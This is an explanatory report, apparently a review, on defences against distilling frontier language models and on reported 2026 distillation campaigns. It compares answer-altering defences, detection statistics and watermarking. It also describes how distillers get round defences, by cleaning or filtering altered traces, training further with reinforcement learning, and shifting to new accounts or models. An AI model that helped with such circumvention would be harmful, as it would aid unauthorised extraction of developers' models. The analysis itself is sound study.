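The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini send a summary of the reasoning trace as a compromise. A summary is easier to read than a long trace, and it can leave out passwords and keys that the model memorised in training. But Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that summaries can contain invented details and skip key steps, so they may mislead the customer about the model's reasoning. Summaries also seem to be a weak barrier to distillation, since Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries, too, left enough information for student models to learn from.

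Hiding the trace also leaves any reasoning in the answer visible. A customer who asks for a proof receives every step of it, and a program shows how to solve the problem it was written for. The developer has to alter the answer to withhold that reasoning.

### Nine defences side by side

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defences that alter a model's answers. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on general tasks. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers, then trained a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each altered set. The teacher did not produce a separate reasoning trace, so any reasoning was in its worked solutions.

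Two ratios describe each defence:

$$\text{effect on the student}=\frac{S(\text{student, defended})}{S(\text{student, undefended})},\qquad \text{cost to users}=1-\frac{S(\text{teacher, defended})}{S(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

*S* is the score on a test. A good defence makes both numbers small. These are the students' scores, with the cost to users averaged over the three tests:

| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) | Cost to users |
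|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
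| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that clearly impaired the student model, and it did so only in mathematics. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the mathematics test had only 500 problems and the programming test only 164.

Paraphrasing the teacher model's answers hurt customers more than it hurt the student model trained on those answers. A second model reworded each answer and sometimes broke the code, which lowered the teacher's programming score by 9–12% but hardly changed the student's.

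Planting wrong answers was even less effective. The teacher wrote convincing but false solutions to a random share of the prompts. At the 30% setting, the teacher's accuracy in mathematics fell by almost a quarter for users, while the student's fell by about one percentage point. One reason may be that the student was already a capable model, and the false answers couldn't remove the part of its score that didn't come from the teacher.

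Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change its final answer, so the filter may also have lost or damaged many of the answers. If so, bad answers caused part of the student's collapse, and the experiment overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone.

The teacher and student models both came from the Qwen family, which may have made distillation easier than between unrelated models. But the simulated distiller used every answer unchanged, and Jiang expects a more careful distiller to do better, for example by checking answers and throwing out the wrong ones.

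### Choosing tokens that teach badly

Paraphrasing changes an answer without regard to what a student model would learn from it. *Antidistillation sampling*, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates how each token would affect a student model's training and favours those that would harm it.

The developer can't see the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, the *proxy*. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a task that the developer wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. Suppose the text so far is *x* and the teacher might write the token *v* next. A student that trained on *v* would change its weights to make *v* more likely:

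$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(v\mid x)$$

The number η is the size of the step. The harm done by *v* is the resulting rise in the loss:

$$\Delta(v)=\ell(\theta')-\ell(\theta)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(v\mid x)$$

The approximation holds for small steps. The product is positive when learning to write *v* moves the weights in a direction that makes the student worse at the task, and negative when it makes the student better.

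The server then chooses the next token with these probabilities, which Hartman and colleagues give in a slightly different notation:

$$\tilde p(v\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v\mid x)+\lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here *p* with the subscript *T* is the teacher's probability, τ is the temperature, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight λ sets how much the harm counts. When λ is 0, the teacher writes normally. At a temperature of 1, this rule does the most expected harm for a given departure from the teacher's probabilities. The departure is measured as in the previous section's distillation formula, with the altered probabilities first.

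In the bridge example, the teacher gave "steel" a probability of 70%, "stone" 20% and "glass" 10%. Suppose the estimated harms are 0, 1 and 2. With the weight λ at 0.5, "steel" falls to 54% and "glass" rises to 21%. With λ at 2, the teacher writes "glass" 71% of the time. This would teach a student something false about bridges, but it would also mislead the customer.

In a long solution these choices add up, because each odd token becomes part of the text from which the teacher continues. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, measured the trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight Llama student, and compared antidistillation sampling with their own method, CALA:

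| Teacher with antidistillation sampling | Its student | Teacher with CALA | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 55.5% |
| 84.0% | 55.7% | 83.5% | 50.8% |
| 78.9% | 50.4% | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| 64.8% | 38.6% | 65.1% | 34.2% |

Moving from the mildest to the strongest setting of antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by about 25 percentage points and the student's by 22, so the developer loses roughly as much as the distiller.

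The customer loses more than accuracy. Both teams found traces that switched language, inserted meaningless words or kept repeating the same phrase, sometimes with a correct answer at the end. A distiller can spot such traces and discard them. The method also takes more time and memory, because the proxy has to run while the teacher writes. In Dao's test, a batch of answers took 89 seconds instead of 26, and peak memory use almost doubled.

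The results depend heavily on the settings. With the same teacher and the same kind of problems, Hartman and colleagues found that even the lowest weight they tested cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%. Both teams were testing antidistillation sampling as a rival to their own methods, so they had little reason to find the settings that made it work best.

CALA trains a small add-on to the teacher's last layer to shift probability towards tokens that mislead a proxy. Other terms in the training loss keep the output close to the teacher's normal output. The proxy is needed only during training, not when the teacher answers, so answering takes only about a fifth longer than with no defence. The developer can adjust the strength of the effect without retraining.

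CALA's student was 3 to 5.5 points weaker than the one from antidistillation sampling at about the same teacher accuracy, a modest improvement. When Dao and colleagues simulated a distiller who discarded the strangest fifth of the traces, CALA's student recovered from 34.2% to 44.6% at the strongest setting, and antidistillation sampling then did slightly better. In a separate blind check, 14 of 50 CALA traces failed a strict test of valid reasoning, as did 19 of 50 from antidistillation sampling. Either method would often mislead a customer who reads the working to check the answer.

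### Removing sentences and changing style

A developer can also edit the trace after the model finishes. Hartman and colleagues list several *trace rewriting* methods. In one, a language model rewrites the trace to make it less useful for training. Others remove the model's remarks to itself, or rearrange the steps while keeping the answer. The customer gets a tidier but less faithful account, and waits longer because a second model has to rewrite it. DistillGuard's results with paraphrasing suggest that rewording gives little protection if all the content survives.

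Hartman's own method, *Thought Anchor Removals* (TARS), deletes content instead. It relies on earlier research which found that a few sentences in a trace, called *thought anchors*, strongly influence the rest. Many of them are plans or expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The method has four steps:

1. The teacher writes its trace and answer without any interference.
2. The server runs the finished text through the teacher once more and scores each sentence by how much attention later sentences pay to it. Only 32 attention heads count, chosen beforehand because they concentrate on a few sentences.
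3. It sorts the sentences by type. Doubts come first, then plans, then checks, then everything else, with the highest scores first within each type.
4. It deletes sentences from the top of the list, up to a limit of between 5 and 30, but never the statement of the problem or the final answer.

Because the editing comes last, it can't change the final answer, and the teacher's accuracy stays the same at every setting. Accuracy alone makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the deletions also make the traces the customer receives less readable and less logical. An automated judge rated these qualities out of 5. On competition problems, the average fell from 4.62 to 4.34 with up to 5 deletions and to 2.56 with up to 30. On the shorter school problems, it fell from 4.89 to 3.12 with up to 10 deletions and to 1.06 with up to 30, which can leave little of a short solution.

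Students trained on the edited traces did worse in mathematics, and the damage generally grew with the number of deletions. However, a 1-billion-weight Llama student did about as well on competition problems with the defence as without it, possibly because its score was already so low. TARS had no clear effect on any of the three students on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge in many subjects. The abstract nevertheless includes MMLU-Pro in its claim of consistent success.

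Deleting sentences, as TARS does, leaves fewer visible traces than antidistillation sampling. When Hartman and colleagues simulated a distiller who asked each question four times and kept the longest answer, TARS remained effective. A similar approach, combined with a filter for repetition, weakened antidistillation sampling. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that TARS fails if a model doesn't reason with the kinds of sentences the method looks for.

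Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, alter the style of the whole answer, but only for users whom the developer suspects of distilling. They first had a 12-billion-weight Gemma teacher answer 200 problems normally and again in each of four styles. One style thinks aloud in informal prose, one wanders off into an irrelevant problem, one follows a wrong approach before correcting it, and one uses dense technical jargon. For each style, the average difference in the model's activations gives a direction, *v*. While the model answers a suspect, the server adds some of that direction to the activations *x*:

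$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. Multiplying by the size of *x* keeps the push in proportion to the activations. The server picks a style at random for each request, so a distiller can't easily learn to recognise one pattern.

With the four styles mixed equally, accuracy on school problems fell by about 9–11% for three of the four students. On competition problems, it fell by 10–12% for two students and by just under 6% for a third. The strongest student lost 6–7% on both tests. Some styles did much more damage on their own. Irrelevant digressions lowered one student's score on school problems by as much as 32%. The most harmful style varied with the student and the task. The effect on multiple-choice questions was far smaller.

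Ordinary customers lose nothing as long as the developer correctly identifies who is distilling its model. But the altered answers have to look genuine, so a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get digressions and jargon without being told why. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the harm from such mistakes to later research. The detector also has to catch most of a distiller's queries. When only half of the student model's training answers were altered, it learned about as well as from normal ones, and the effect became pronounced only at 75% or more.

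The paper also reports a more serious weakness. Simple paraphrasing did not remove the effect, but a capable language model could clean up the answers, and student models then learned from them easily. Some of the disruptive styles became better training material than before because they were long and detailed.

### Shared random numbers

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, May 2026) leaves every answer as the teacher would have written it and changes only the random numbers the server uses to pick tokens. It targets distillers who spread requests over many accounts to avoid notice.

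The server sorts each question into a group of similar questions and counts how many questions from that group the account has already asked. It then calculates the seed from the group and the count. For example, a customer's fifth question about quadratic equations gets the seed for "quadratic equations, number five". The sixth gets a different seed, so the answers this customer sees vary as much as usual. But every other account's fifth question about quadratic equations gets the same seed as this customer's fifth. If 50 accounts ask the same questions in the same order, they all receive the same answer to each question instead of 50 different ones.

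Copies teach a student nothing new. In the simplest case, where there is only one kind of request, let *K* be the number of accounts and *T* the number of answers each collects. The usual bounds on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrink at these rates:

$$\text{normal sampling: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}\qquad\qquad\text{shared seeds: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With 50 accounts and 20,000 answers each, a million answers count as only 20,000, and the bound is about seven times as large. The benefit is smaller for real questions. If the distiller's questions fall into *N* groups, the main term of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*NT*), so a distiller with varied questions gets more out of each account.

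Diao and colleagues tested this with a Qwen teacher model with 397 billion weights, which answered ten versions of each question. Versions in the same group shared a seed with 70% probability, to imitate imperfect grouping.

| Test and student | Before training | After normal answers | After answers with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, Llama (8 billion weights) | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
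| School problems, DeepSeek-Math (7 billion) | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition problems, Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition problems, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen (7 billion) | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The student models gained 56% to 81% as much as they would have from normal answers. This is a useful reduction, and ordinary customers are almost unaffected. The defence does disadvantage people with a good reason to ask similar questions from several accounts, such as academics running large tests. The researchers suggest giving them separate access.

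The experiment favoured the defence, though, because the distiller asked for ten versions of everything. The method does little against a distiller whose questions are all different. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a student's score with only 1,000 varied questions, and shared seeds would hardly have affected them. Grouping also has to be fairly accurate. In a test with image generators, the students' images were almost as good as usual when the grouping accuracy and the shared part of the randomness were both 70%, and became much worse only at 90% and above.

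### Defences after reinforcement learning

All these experiments measured the student immediately after distillation, although a capable distiller would probably train it further with RL. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had included this step when testing a defence. They note that even Anthropic's evaluation in its August 2026 risk report left it out.

Antidistillation sampling was tested at three strengths, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights that had been through reinforcement learning as the teacher and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights as the student. The three settings reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Even the mildest is probably unsuitable for a commercial service, since few customers would accept a model that is 10% worse.

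Immediately after distillation, the defence seemed to work, because students trained on the altered text scored lower than one trained on normal text. After RL, the students from the 10% and 30% settings had almost entirely caught up. They also did better than a student given RL without distillation, so the altered text had still helped them. The gap remained only at the 86% setting, where the teacher had become so bad that the student had little to learn from it.

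This test used one small student model and, like the rest of the study, covered only mathematics. RL works best on problems like these, whose answers a computer can check, so a defence might last longer in legal writing or medical advice. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar results for larger models, because developers already combine the two methods at larger scale, but they haven't shown it.

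Nobody seems to have run the same test on the newer defences, so any prediction about them is a guess. TARS may be especially vulnerable, because RL might restore what it removes. It deletes sentences in which the model decides to plan, check or change course, and Venhoff and colleagues found that RL mostly teaches models when to make such moves. Shared seeds could hold up better, because they reduce the variety of solutions the student sees, and RL can't reinforce a solution the student never finds.

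### Whether a useful answer has to be a useful lesson

Both Jiang and Javaheri et al. suspect that this problem is not limited to any one method. A customer pays for the teacher's response to a prompt, and a student learns to produce that same response. If an altered answer is still correct and contains the same information, the student can learn from it about as well as the customer can use it. If the alteration removes information or adds errors, the answer becomes less useful to both. Javaheri et al. give the example of a researcher and a distiller, who may send the same request for a mathematical proof and would both be worse served by one with missing steps. Competition makes this harder for the developer, because customers can move to a rival whose model is less protected but more pleasant to use.

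As Jiang says of his own results, this is an argument from experience, not a proof of impossibility. It assumes that customers and student models benefit from the same parts of an answer, which isn't always true. An engineer who asks whether a bolt will hold may need only a yes or no, while a student model would gain far more from the calculation. Hiding the reasoning exploits that difference. But the reasoning is part of the product in much of what customers pay most for, including software, proofs and explanations. That may be why removing the explanations in DistillGuard didn't affect the student's programming performance, since the code itself showed how to solve the problem.

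The newer defences look for other differences between customers and distillers. Diao and colleagues use the fact that a distiller needs many different answers, while a customer needs only one good one. This is the best reply so far to the argument, because the customer loses nothing, but it works only against people who ask similar questions from several accounts. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method, which they call a low-cost deterrent, depends on knowing who is asking, so most of the difficulty moves to detection. Distillers lose some money if they have to pay for a good model to clean up the answers, and they may waste a whole training run if they don't notice the problem.

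Hartman and colleagues try to do damage that neither the customer nor the distiller will notice. But a customer who can't tell that a step is missing can't allow for it. Dao and colleagues make a more modest claim, that CALA offers a better trade-off between usefulness and protection. They warn that it shouldn't be taken as protection against every form of distillation, and list paraphrasing and automated checking of the traces among the attacks they haven't tested.

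A developer can refuse to answer questions on a narrow subject if it accepts the loss to customers. Anthropic's safeguards stop its Claude Fable 5 model from answering cybersecurity requests. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that these refusals had foiled a rival developer's attempt to use Fable to improve its own model's cyber abilities. This is a single case, reported by the company defending its own model. Refusing might work because it gives a student model almost nothing to learn from, whereas an altered answer still contains most of what the student needs.

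Cybersecurity suits this approach because most customers rarely need help with it, requests about it are fairly easy to recognise, and the skills can do serious harm if misused. But the approach also hinders defenders, as happened when other models' safeguards blocked an investigation by Hugging Face staff. A developer might reduce this problem by giving known security teams separate access.

Refusals can't protect reasoning in general, for much the same reason that gradient routing can't confine it. A developer whose model refused every request that called for some reasoning in the answer would have very little left to sell. A distiller could also collect ordinary programming answers, which any coding model has to give, and then train the student on computer security separately.

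## Reported distillation campaigns and how they are detected

Altered answers can still teach a student model, so developers mostly try to find the customers who are distilling and close their accounts. In two 2026 reports, Anthropic attributed more than 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese companies that had no permission to use them. The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly good, though most of it comes from the affected companies or the US government. The evidence of how much the accused companies gained is much weaker. Detection can also harm honest customers, because a detector that makes few mistakes per account can still flag about twenty of them for every distiller.

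### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's campaign may have been as useful as a larger one, because it collected reasoning and had Claude grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning.

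Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

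Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven companies of distillation and gave totals for five. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Company | Period counted (2026) | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
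| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. But Palisade had already tested Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models in the replication experiments it published in May. Most of the 151 million exchanges therefore came too late to affect those models, so any effect on them must have come mainly from earlier exchanges not included in that total.

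The totals also include exchanges that never became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot's customers believed Claude's answers came from Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

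OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes a smaller operation that tried to extract the reasoning OpenAI keeps hidden. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the company counted 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI did not disclose how many succeeded. It believes people associated with Moonshot formed the core of the group, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence.

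Independent researchers had extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, so at least the weakness was real. They could no longer extract it after the companies acknowledged their report.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train its latest model, Kimi K3. The July campaign is poor evidence for that, because K3 came out on 16 July, eight days before the campaign peaked. Only the small number of attempts in early July could have contributed to K3.

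### Checking the government's dates

On 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in memorandum NSTM-4, but named no companies. According to Uren (2026) in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, the government promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop good practice and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. Uren thought these steps were reasonable but unlikely to stop anyone.

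In a joint advisory issued on 8 September as AA26-251A, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies claim the companies did so "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cautions that this is an inference and that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction.

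The advisory lists the teachers that each company used, and for some it also names the student models. That makes a simple check possible, because a teacher released after a student was trained cannot have taught it. These are some of the pairs in SecureWorld's summary:

| Student, with its first release | Teacher named | Teacher's release | Does the order fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | Several GPT-4 variants | From March 2023 | Yes, for the earlier variants |
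| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Not for the first releases |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not for the first releases |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not for the first releases |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Only just |

DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so some of the later teachers could have contributed to the updates. R1's update came out in May, too early for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most likely the list covers every model DeepSeek queried over a long campaign, and the advisory, or SecureWorld's summary of it, linked the whole list to DeepSeek's two best-known models. DeepSeek may well have distilled all of these teachers, but most of them did not contribute to the first V3 or R1.

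This also weakens one of the advisory's most quoted claims, that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. Only teacher models available by late 2024 could have supplied such data for the original V3.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, which left enough time to improve a nearly finished model through distillation but hardly enough to build one. A senior White House official had already made the same accusation in July, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). Yet Anthropic's September report names its Opus models as Moonshot's main target, and the only attempt to distil Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The government may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, but outsiders can't check it.

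### The replies, and what the students gained

None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In July, Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

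In talks with American officials that month, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

Some critics also see a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained models on their work illegally. These allegations make it harder for the developers to argue that nobody may learn from another's output without permission, though they don't excuse the fraudulent accounts.

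The best evidence from outside the accusers is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers confirm that Chinese developers distil American models and that some say so openly, but they don't confirm the accusers' claims about fraudulent accounts or scale.

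The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model gained. In Muennighoff and colleagues' work, a student trained on 1,000 selected traces did almost as well as one trained on all 59,000. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are about 190 times the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models. If Anthropic's count is right, Alibaba had more than enough material, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how much of it was useful.

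Anthropic says its own research found that distillation considerably improves a student model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says a student can become more capable in biology or cyberattacks even when the exchanges contain little about either. The September report gives no figures for these experiments, so outsiders can't judge how large the effects were.

Measuring the gain from distillation would require training the same base model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. Only the accused companies could do this for the models in question. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data.

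The effects of American developers' tighter defences may be more informative. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that sources told Reuters in November that better safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot's work. If that is true, the American models' answers had been very useful to both companies. But the sources are anonymous, and new limits on computing power were also threatening both companies' models at the time.

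### Finding a campaign among ordinary customers

Distillation can rarely be detected from a single request. In an example from Anthropic's February report, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send this request, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability.

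Detectors therefore look for patterns across many requests:

- An account may send highly repetitive prompts, concentrate on the abilities that are most valuable for training, or use its full allowance from the first day, whereas most new customers start slowly.
- Several accounts may share a means of payment, follow the same timetable or send matching prompts.
- A group of accounts may change its behaviour when a rival developer reaches a new stage of its work, as MiniMax's accounts did.

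The links between accounts matter because each account may look normal on its own. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A programmer using a coding agent heavily could legitimately reach that number. In the OpenAI case, each user made only about four attempts in two days. A limit on volume would have missed nearly all of them, but OpenAI found them by the wording of their prompts. It later identified more than 15,000 users with similar prompts.

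Some campaigns can be detected only when several companies combine what they see. Anthropic says that Zhipu, to improve its model's computer security skills, collected solutions to security exercises from another American developer's model and had Claude grade them. Each company could see only its own part of this, and neither solving nor grading security exercises is unusual.

OpenAI shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, and Anthropic passes technical details to other developers and cloud companies. The joint advisory recommends much more sharing, but SecureWorld observes that it doesn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection the participants would have. The participants are competitors, and they would be sharing information about their customers.

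Detection can also come too late, and blocking distillers may only move them to other accounts or to competitors' models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another group. Anthropic's refusals on cybersecurity led Zhipu to give up on Fable 5, but its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another developer's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

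### How many honest customers a good detector flags

Anthropic doesn't publish error rates for its detectors, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. A detector flags 95% of the distillers and only 1% of everyone else. If *r* is the share of accounts that belong to distillers, *t* the share of distillers it flags and *f* the share of honest customers it flags, then the chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is:

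$$P(\text{distiller}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{rt}{rt+(1-r)f}$$

The detector flags 4,750 distillers and 99,950 honest customers, so the chance is only 4.5%. The detector isn't a bad one. Honest customers outnumber distillers by about 2,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags. Fewer false alarms help a great deal:

| Honest customers flagged by mistake | Their number | Distillers flagged | Chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller |
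|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,950 | 4,750 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 9,995 | 4,750 | 32% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 4,750 | 83% |

The developer could also apply a second test to the flagged accounts. Suppose it catches 90% of the remaining distillers and wrongly flags 2% of the honest customers. That leaves 4,275 distillers and about 2,000 honest customers, so the chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller rises to 68%.

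This calculation optimistically assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A university laboratory running a large benchmark sends repetitive prompts, concentrates on difficult problems and starts at full speed, so both tests may well wrongly flag it for the same reasons.

Judging linked accounts together can work much better. Suppose 100 accounts share a payment method. If all of them are honest and the original detector wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 1%, it will flag about one, and the chance that it flags ten or more is less than one in 10 million. If the accounts belong to a distiller, it will flag about 95. A developer that acted only against groups with at least ten flags would therefore hardly ever be wrong.

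But honest accounts that share a payment card often have other things in common. If a company's 100 programmers use the same coding agent with the same instructions, the detector may flag either none or all of them. Resellers also make it harder to ban only the distillers. In one case, Anthropic found a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed a distiller's traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so banning the whole network would also cut off people who may not have known whose accounts they were using.

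### Identity checks and quietly worse answers

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what the developer does with its results. Anthropic may ask suspicious customers to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that distillers had exploited most often. An honest customer who passes loses a few minutes and some privacy. Even the detector with the 1% error rate in the example above might be tolerable for this purpose, although an honest customer without suitable identity documents could lose access altogether.

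A ban does more harm when it is mistaken, especially to a business that has built its product around one model. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to an illicit campaign, but it doesn't explain how confident it has to be.

The joint advisory also recommends a more controversial response: giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The answers might contain less reasoning, reach a correct result by a different path or vary in style. A distiller who knew about the change would look for a way round it. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. But a developer that mistakes a researcher for a distiller wouldn't know to tell them.

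The Next Web objects that every false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to find out. At a 1% error rate, this would affect almost 100,000 people in the example. A banned customer can at least complain. Undisclosed drops in quality could also distort research, for instance if an evaluator published scores for a model performing below its normal level.

The benefit is uncertain too. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's student model lost little performance when only half of its training answers were altered, so a detector that catches half of a distiller's accounts would achieve little while spoiling the answers for many honest customers. Quiet degradation needs a detector that misses few distillers and flags very few honest customers, and a developer with a detector that good could close the accounts instead.

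### Tracing a finished student

If a developer misses a distillation campaign, it may still be able to show afterwards that a rival's model learned from its own. One possible tool is a *text watermark*, a slight statistical preference in a model's choice of words that only someone with a secret key can detect.

In a common design, the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, with a new division at each position. The server then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A student trained on the text learns some of these preferences along with everything else. To test a suspect model, an examiner has it write a large amount of text and counts the green tokens. If *G* of *n* tokens are green, the test statistic is:

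$$z=\frac{G-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If a model never learned from the watermarked text, about half of its tokens should be green, and *z* should usually lie between −2 and 2. If 51% of a suspect model's tokens are green, *z* is 0.6 for a sample of 1,000 tokens, which is well within that range, but 6.3 for 100,000 tokens, which has a probability of less than one in a billion of happening by chance. The examiner has to leave out repeated phrases, because otherwise the same evidence would be counted many times.

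*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is possible to detect that a model was trained on watermarked text even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked (p < 0.00001). But *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a distiller who expects a watermark can remove it from the student model and keep what the student learned. Detecting a clear watermark in a model is therefore strong evidence of distillation, but failing to find one does little to rule it out.

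Watermarks are also weaker in code and calculations than in essays, because a line of code or a step in a calculation often allows only one wording and so can't carry much of a signal. The distillers in these reports wanted code and reasoning most.

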